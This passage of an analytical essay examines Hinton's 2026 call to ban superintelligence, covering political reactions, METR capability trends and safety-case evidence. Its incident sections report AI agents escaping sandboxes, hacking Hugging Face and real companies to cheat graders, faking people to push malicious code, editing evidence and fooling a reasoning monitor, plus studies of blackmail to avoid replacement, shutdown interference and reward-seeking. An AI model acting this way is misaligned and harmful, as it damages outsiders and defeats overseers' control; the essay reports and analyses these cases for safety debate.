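Trump said those words in Ireland on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He was responding to the general alarm about AI and didn't mention Hinton or Sobel. He accepted that the government could introduce guardrails, but said that "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson was more cautious, and wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" to keep AI from getting out of control, without losing the American lead over China.

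Trump was blunter the next day, when he phoned Huang, who was on stage at the All-In Summit. He said "The robots will not be taking over" and called the whole thing a hoax (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). He also dismissed efforts to slow AI as politically motivated or a Chinese scheme (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*). Huang told the same audience that people should take whistleblowers seriously, and praised Jacob Coxon's "great courage" in criticising Anthropic.

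On 22 September Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). A week later he and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred to work with the companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The administration's policy was more moderate than the president's language, since it would have little need for external reviews if it thought the danger was entirely a hoax.

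The argument about China is strongest against a ban in only one country. If the United States stopped and China didn't, Americans would face the same risk of catastrophe, perhaps slightly later, and would have less influence over how anyone built the technology. Supporters of a ban reply that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. That is true, but a government that expects to keep control will still want to be first, so the reply will only persuade governments that already believe control is unlikely.

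An agreement that both countries kept would answer the objection. The economics writer James Pethokoukis thinks such an agreement is absurd. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, he objects less to the technology in *AI 2040* than to its agreement between the United States and China, which he treats as a premise that discredits the rest. Huang is closer to the campaigners on this point. He told Klein that the two countries should cooperate on AI safety because unsafe work by either could harm the whole world. He could be right even though he has another reason to want good relations, which is that Nvidia would like to sell more chips in China.

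### Critics who fear superintelligence and a ban

Bostrom, who has worried about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, finds that under many of his assumptions the best course is to move quickly until a system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Researchers would use the pause to study the system that worries them instead of a weaker predecessor. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

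A long ban could create what researchers call an overhang. Suppose chips continue to improve while nobody may train larger models, and the compute available for a given price doubles every two years. After ten years, a company could buy 32 times as much compute for the same price as when the ban began. If legislators then lifted the ban all at once, developers could skip several generations of models from which they would have learned what was going wrong. Legislators could avoid this by raising the limit gradually, but a ban as simple as the one in the 2025 Statement doesn't require them to.

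Someone who believes superintelligence is dangerous and near could still share Marcus's objection to a permanent ban in one country or Amodei's fear that careless developers would ignore a ban. These arguments are therefore harder for Hinton's supporters to answer than Huang's. The supporters would have to show that other countries would join the ban and that researchers would use the delay to make superintelligence safer.

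## What the AI incidents of 2026 show

Hinton's two-sentence statement of September 2026 does not mention any incidents. Other people supplied the examples, chiefly the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel called it the first known case of an AI system hacking another company on its own and used it to argue for his bill. Amodei gave it as a reason for slowing down. Ma reports that Hinton brought it up himself on 24 September, telling the Atlantic that the agents had worked out how to collaborate and had conspired to deceive researchers.

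By 7 September, when Narayan made his statement to Parliament about the summer's incidents, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute had also disclosed cases. The cases described here all began in "capture the flag" tests, in which an agent has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Researchers use these tests to measure how much damage a skilled hacker could do with the model, so they usually turn off the filters that stop customers from using it for hacking.

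### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of them, and some may have no known solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from an internal research model. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access and were supposed to work separately. The hacking filters were off, and so were the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

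The agents found flaws in the software around them and used them to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. They then divided up the work, with some looking for weaknesses, others looking for passwords and others coordinating. In the second week of July they broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the tests. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool that monitors the company's security.

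The attacks on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but they had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found its answer. They continued the attacks for days to try to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not include.

Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI's summary describes a lot of cheating and unauthorised communication, but no conspiracy to deceive its researchers. Hinton may have had in mind the separate investigation that METR and Redwood Research, an AI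 safety group, published on the same day.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, almost eight weeks after one of its teams had first noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet. The staff who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise what those signs meant. They closed one known route and rebuilt the affected software, which happened to delete the messages. They then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again.

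OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) adds that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. The day before that disclosure, the company had reported a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). On 25 September it disclosed more hacks, and Ma reports that some happened after it had added safeguards.

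### Anthropic's four incidents

In July Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 tests in which its models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore not the first of its kind, although Sobel could not have known that. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

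The same outside contractor had built all four tests. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not say which systems were off limits.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it identified the accounts as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after it was unable to abort its task.

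These attacks didn't require superhuman skill. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in the first three incidents the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

Anthropic first explained the incidents as operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it changed its mind, and it now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It regrets having inferred the models' beliefs from what they said about them.

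It reached this view partly by replaying the incidents. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point, changed the evidence it saw and watched what it did. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked about as often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, because in most replays it carried on.

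### The AI Security Institute's test

The British government's testers had a similar experience. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had turned off the filters and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary.

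The agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages that later agents found and used.

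The editing adds something significant, because Anthropic had found no attempt by its models to conceal evidence in its own four incidents. LeCun's explanation about leaky sandboxes doesn't fit this case, because the agent never escaped its sandbox.

On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. The maintainer had refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

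The test was partly to blame, because faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

| Incident | Internet access | Most serious known effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Blocked, but the agents got through | Intrusion into 41 Hugging Face servers | Hugging Face's security team, then an alert at OpenAI |
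| Anthropic, four incidents | Open by mistake | Malicious package on 15 systems; a company's records deleted | Searches of old test records |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Given deliberately | Attempted attack on a software project, which failed | A security alert during the tests |

### Replaying the attack on the maintainer

The institute wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for a fictional character. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code. It worked from a summary of its progress, as agents often do on long tasks, and another program simulated the internet. The researchers inserted up to 16 statements into the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

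With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 additions. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Both counts include preparations as well as attempts. Because the sample was small, the true rate in the last test could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

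Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question, since just three models showed a clear gap between answers and conduct when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

The researchers asked the question separately from the task, and a model may answer a direct question correctly without ever considering it during a long piece of work. The correct answers therefore don't establish that the models knew what they were doing when they attacked. The written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. A person who didn't think about the victim would still be to blame, but the remedy might differ from the one for knowingly causing harm.

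Mythos 5's excuses were often very poor. It treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that he was fictional, although many real programmers use them. It sometimes cited dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, when the year was 2026. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, because every invalid argument they identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue.

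They suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the training data. Anthropic had access but couldn't find a single cause. It found examples of biased reasoning during training, but the rate did not rise as training went on. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during one training run that helped produce its research model. If training can cause the problem, developers may be able to train it away, but they may also make it worse without noticing.

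### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
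| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's became worse with each generation. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might deliver one against an easier target.

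OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the opposite for supply-chain attacks. Both can be right, because a model may behave better on average but worse in one dangerous situation. In 89% of runs, Astra's reasoning correctly stated that the results were fabricated. Astra might act more carefully when it thinks the consequences are real, but the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

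The improvement in Anthropic's models is uncertain for a different reason. The newer models suspected that someone was testing their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. The institute says it can't tell whether the newer models behave better in general or only when they suspect a test.

Opus 5's rate of harmful behavior varied widely between tests. It tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of the institute's simulated challenges. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In the replay of the attack on the maintainer, Opus 5 often attacked even as it wrote that this would cause harm. None of these figures alone is a sound estimate of the probability that Opus 5 will misbehave in actual use.

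Even Opus 5.5's perfect score does not prove that it never attacks. If its true attack rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no attacks in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate somewhat below 1% would therefore be hard to detect in a test of this size, and a company may run many thousands of agents. A September correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns more generally that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

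### Blackmail and resistance to shutdown

Ma's article on Hinton's Atlantic interview also mentions a model that tried to blackmail a human researcher. The best-known example of a model attempting blackmail comes from an experiment in which the target was a fictional company executive.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, gave AI models access to a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a model would try blackmail in an ordinary office.

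Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Mythos 5 seems to have reacted in the opposite way, excusing its attacks by treating them as part of a simulation. Thinking that a situation is artificial can give a model a reason to behave well, if it expects its conduct to be judged, or an excuse to do harm, if it thinks the victim is imaginary.

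Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, tested shutdown more directly in 2025. It gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then explicitly told the models they tested that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the models stopped resisting. This suggests that o3 was confused about which instruction took priority and wasn't trying to survive for its own sake. Hinton's argument doesn't depend on AI systems valuing survival for its own sake, though, since in his account a system protects itself because it has a job to finish.

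Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards never resort to blackmail in this test. That is progress, but the scenario is famous and developers know what to look for. Anthropic's pre-release tests also did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

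### How much the missing safeguards matter

Opponents of a ban can fairly object that the testers had switched off protections that customers' systems have. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could reduce its model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents.

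The incidents were also rare by one measure. The first three Anthropic found involved six of about 141,000 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, or roughly one in 23,500. But Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs at the institute, about 21%, so a low average over many easier tests does not rule out a serious problem in a few hard ones.

Hacking tests are also unusual because the agent's job is to attack something, which gives it much more reason to break into a stranger's computer than an accountant's AI assistant would have. Anthropic thinks similar misconduct is unlikely in ordinary use, and the institute says its findings may not apply to other kinds of work.

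The fact that safeguards were missing is less reassuring about future models. Developers have to turn off some protections to find out what a new model can do, and they do this inside the company before anyone else has used it. Hinton worries that the danger starts with this kind of testing. OpenAI also expects openly available models to reach similar abilities soon, which would let other people run capable agents without safeguards.

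Anthropic tried new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had argued so persistently that its surroundings were simulated that the monitor accepted the claim. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. The result should worry any company that relies mainly on reading its models' reasoning, even if nothing has gone wrong there yet.

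### From these agents to a superintelligence

The incidents are good evidence for part of Hinton's argument about subgoals. Without being asked, some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect passwords, information and access that might be useful to the group. They also found new ways around their restrictions within days of OpenAI's repairs in early July. This was a limited form of resisting correction, whether or not the agents understood it that way.

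But these were not cases of loss of control in the strict sense. The institute stopped its agents within an hour of discovering them. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing, but was still able to end the runs and lock away the model responsible. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents.

Sobel's article goes much further, claiming that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself, and that nobody would control it. To draw that conclusion from the incidents, he would need to show that more capable agents will keep the same faults despite better training, and that they will improve at avoiding detection faster than people improve at detecting them. The results for Anthropic's newest models count against the first claim, unless those models have merely learned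 to recognise tests, while the trend in OpenAI's models supports it. The clearest warning sign for the second is that Mythos 5's bad reasoning misled a monitor, apparently without the model trying to deceive it.

Someone who accepts both claims has a strong reason not to build a superintelligence yet, but even someone who doubts them can conclude that companies should isolate their tests properly, monitor them as they run and tell outsiders quickly when something goes wrong. Narayan thinks such precautions would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, which is plausible for the agents of 2026. But the precautions depend on people being able to contain the system they are testing, and Hinton expects people to lose that ability.

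## How near superintelligence is and whether its safety could be shown

Hinton's call for a ban "now" depends on two claims, that superintelligence could arrive soon and that nobody can yet show it would be safe. The second claim is much easier to support, because outside reviewers already find the safety evidence for today's models inadequate. The first is harder because, although AI is improving very fast, nobody can measure how far it still is from superintelligence.

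### How METR measures progress

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of computer tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The best model at the time had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

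METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h* hours, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed on 80% of tasks that take people just under seven hours, and on about 9% of tasks that take them 270 hours.

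The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A 50% horizon also describes average success across tasks of that length, and an agent may do much better or worse on a particular task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

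### Another year of the trend

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, and the best public models would reach about 270 hours by November 2027, nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

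The rate of growth is better established than the starting point. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the times in the new set are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that no reasonable treatment of the human times changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the true figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

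Cheating makes the figures even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed an answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs as failures.

Forecasters have found the trend hard to predict even a few months ahead. Early in 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours so soon that she concluded, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that her guess had been too low. The November figure is close to that guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then. *METR Time Horizons*, another analysis from early 2026, put growth at tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or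 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets, but this had not happened by November.

### Why 270 hours would not be superintelligence

METR compares AI with skilled professionals who are new to a project, whereas superintelligence would far exceed the best people at nearly everything. An agent that completed half of all seven-week programming projects would be very valuable and might put many programmers out of work, but it could still be worse than a good scientist at choosing what to study. Conversely, a system with a modest time horizon might become dangerous if it were exceptionally good at hacking or persuasion.

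The tasks are also mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and a program can usually check the answers. Reinforcement learning works best under these conditions. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

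METR has tried to include more work that requires judgement. It asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers might use, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

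This measure has a practical limit. To time two specialists on each of 50 tasks of 270 hours, METR would have to pay for 27,000 hours of work, more than 13 years for one person. If the trend continues for another year, METR may well be unable to confirm it.

### AI research by AI

Hinton expects superintelligence soon mostly because of automated AI research, and the companies now publish figures on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list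 prices, and the heaviest users about $23,000. OpenAI still described people as central to the work.

On these figures, the tasks at which OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time are roughly a tenth as long as METR's 27 hours. If agents' performance on real research improved as fast as their performance on METR's tasks, it would be about a year behind. Naam (2026), an author and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is improving much more slowly and that the gap is growing. Naam used a stricter standard of 80% success. Faisal reports that, by this standard, Google's agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes and OpenAI's 16 minutes. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

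This is good evidence against reading METR's chart as a measure of ordinary research work, but weaker evidence about how soon agents could replace researchers. People choose which tasks to give to an agent, and some may be impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. He also had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. But Epoch AI's own trial supports him. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

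Agents can speed up research long before they can do all of it. In a November assessment of Anthropic, much of which the company redacted, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, although Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. The estimated speed-up surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

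At double the pace, a year's progress takes six months. This leads to an intelligence explosion only if each improvement speeds up the next, and the public evidence covers too short a period to establish that. OpenAI is nevertheless aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

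### What forecasters expect

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that AI's rapid advances in mathematics had persuaded him to expect much faster progress. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil argued that it would take longer. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected.

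The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is much older. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task without help | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | Median of three years |
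| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, Nov. 2026 | Near-full automation of research at Anthropic | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Patel, Nov. 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel, Nov. 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, Nov. 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
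| Erdil, Nov. 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano, Nov. 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from forecasting different events. AI could automate research at one company years before it outperformed people at everything. Researchers surveyed by Grace and her colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. Because the two questions are nearly the same, the answers are better evidence of how people respond to surveys than of how AI will develop.

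Hinton's expectation that AI will exceed human intelligence within a decade is well inside this range. Patel's forecast moved by years in a few months and may move back, which is a reason for caution about all the dates. But someone who wants a law in force before superintelligence arrives doesn't need to know the most likely date. Erdil, who expects a longer wait than most of the people he was debating with, still sees a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and a treaty could easily take that long to negotiate.

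### Why today's models seem safe enough

A developer can argue that a system is safe because it is too weak to do great harm, because people could stop it, or because it wouldn't try to. A superintelligence would not be weak, and Hinton doubts that people could stop it. The case for its safety would therefore depend mainly on good evidence about its goals.

The most reassuring evidence about existing models is that their abilities are limited. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. METR reviewed that part of Anthropic's risk report in October and tentatively agreed, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of safeguards and alignment training. This reason for confidence weakens as models become more capable, whether or not alignment improves.

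METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from its models automating research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

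Anthropic's own assessment has become slightly less favourable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment "very low" before raising it to "low" in the August report, although it thought the evidence might also support the earlier rating.

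Outside testing before a model's release often doesn't address alignment. METR (2026) had ten working days in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to judge how much the model would speed up Anthropic's research. METR states in its summary that it did not try to assess the model's alignment. That was a reasonable use of ten days, but it means the public shouldn't treat an independent evaluation as evidence that a model is safe.

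### How many tests would be enough

If researchers test a system *n* times and it never does anything dangerous, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate in such tests is below about 3/*n*. By the same rule, a drug company that sees no case of a side effect in 3,000 patients can conclude that the side effect probably affects fewer than one patient in 1,000.

A superintelligence might have far more opportunities to do harm. If it had a million chances a year to take control, and people would accept at most a 1% risk each year, it could fail no more than about once in every 100 million chances. Researchers would need some 300 million successful tests to show this. They could perhaps run that many automatically, but each test would have to resemble a real opportunity closely enough for the result to apply. The system would also have to be unable to tell the two apart, because a model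 that recognises a test, unlike a drug with side effects, may behave better until the test is over.

Research on reward-seeking has produced evidence for this worry. A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to do what people want, or only what earns a high score from the grader, the person or program that scores its outputs. The two look alike as long as the grader rewards what people want. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, which describes a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader rewarded.

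The result comes from a single run without safety training, so it doesn't establish how released models behave, but it does show that more training can make this problem worse. In December researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed an explanation in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their mathematical framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. If the prediction is right, developers who broaden a model's training to make it more generally capable may also make it more inclined to please the grader, and such a model would pass nearly any test it recognised as a test.

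Researchers would not have to rely on a model's behaviour if they could read its goals from its internal workings. This is one hope for interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was giving up its main aim of fully explaining models, because this had proved difficult. It will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors. But the team says the tools are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

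The change of priorities is sensible if powerful systems are coming soon. But it makes certifying a superintelligence less likely, because a complete account of a network's mechanisms would have been the best substitute for hundreds of millions of tests.

### Climate science and medicines as models for consensus

The signatories of the 2025 Statement would lift the ban only after broad scientific consensus, which suggests a consensus like the one on climate change. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its scientists assess published research and express their confidence on a fixed scale, where "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. In 1995 the panel cautiously reported a discernible human influence on the climate, but it did not call that influence unequivocal until 2021. Climate scientists had the advantage of studying warming that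 was already under way, so they could check their models against new measurements each decade.

Hinton's comparison with medicines suggests a different procedure. The FDA's own reviewers decide whether the evidence for one product is good enough for one use. They sometimes ask outside experts to vote first, but they don't wait for scientists in general to agree. Companies usually test a drug on a small group of people before trying it on thousands, and the agency can withdraw approval if a problem appears later.

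These procedures could lead to opposite decisions about the same system. A few dozen officials might approve a superintelligence while a large minority of scientists objected, which would satisfy a law modelled on the FDA but not the 2025 Statement. Early drug trials and the power to withdraw approval also have no good equivalent for a system that could escape during its first test and that nobody could recall.

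### Who could declare a consensus

Two bodies could plausibly make the assessment. One is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, in which about 100 experts review the evidence for some 30 governments. The other is the 40-member scientific panel on AI that the United Nations General Assembly agreed to create in August 2025. Neither has the job of certifying a superintelligence, and AI companies might object to Bengio because he signed the 2025 Statement. Scientists employed by the companies have the opposite interest. A panel could include both Statement signatories and company scientists, and publish each member's estimate so that readers could see whether the estimates varied by employer.

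Fixing the question in advance would help. Governments might ask each member for the probability that a particular system, built by a particular method, would escape human control within ten years. They might count it as consensus if 95% of the members put the probability below one in 1,000. Both numbers are illustrations, and a legislator could reasonably choose stricter ones, but without any numbers every side could claim that the consensus supported it.

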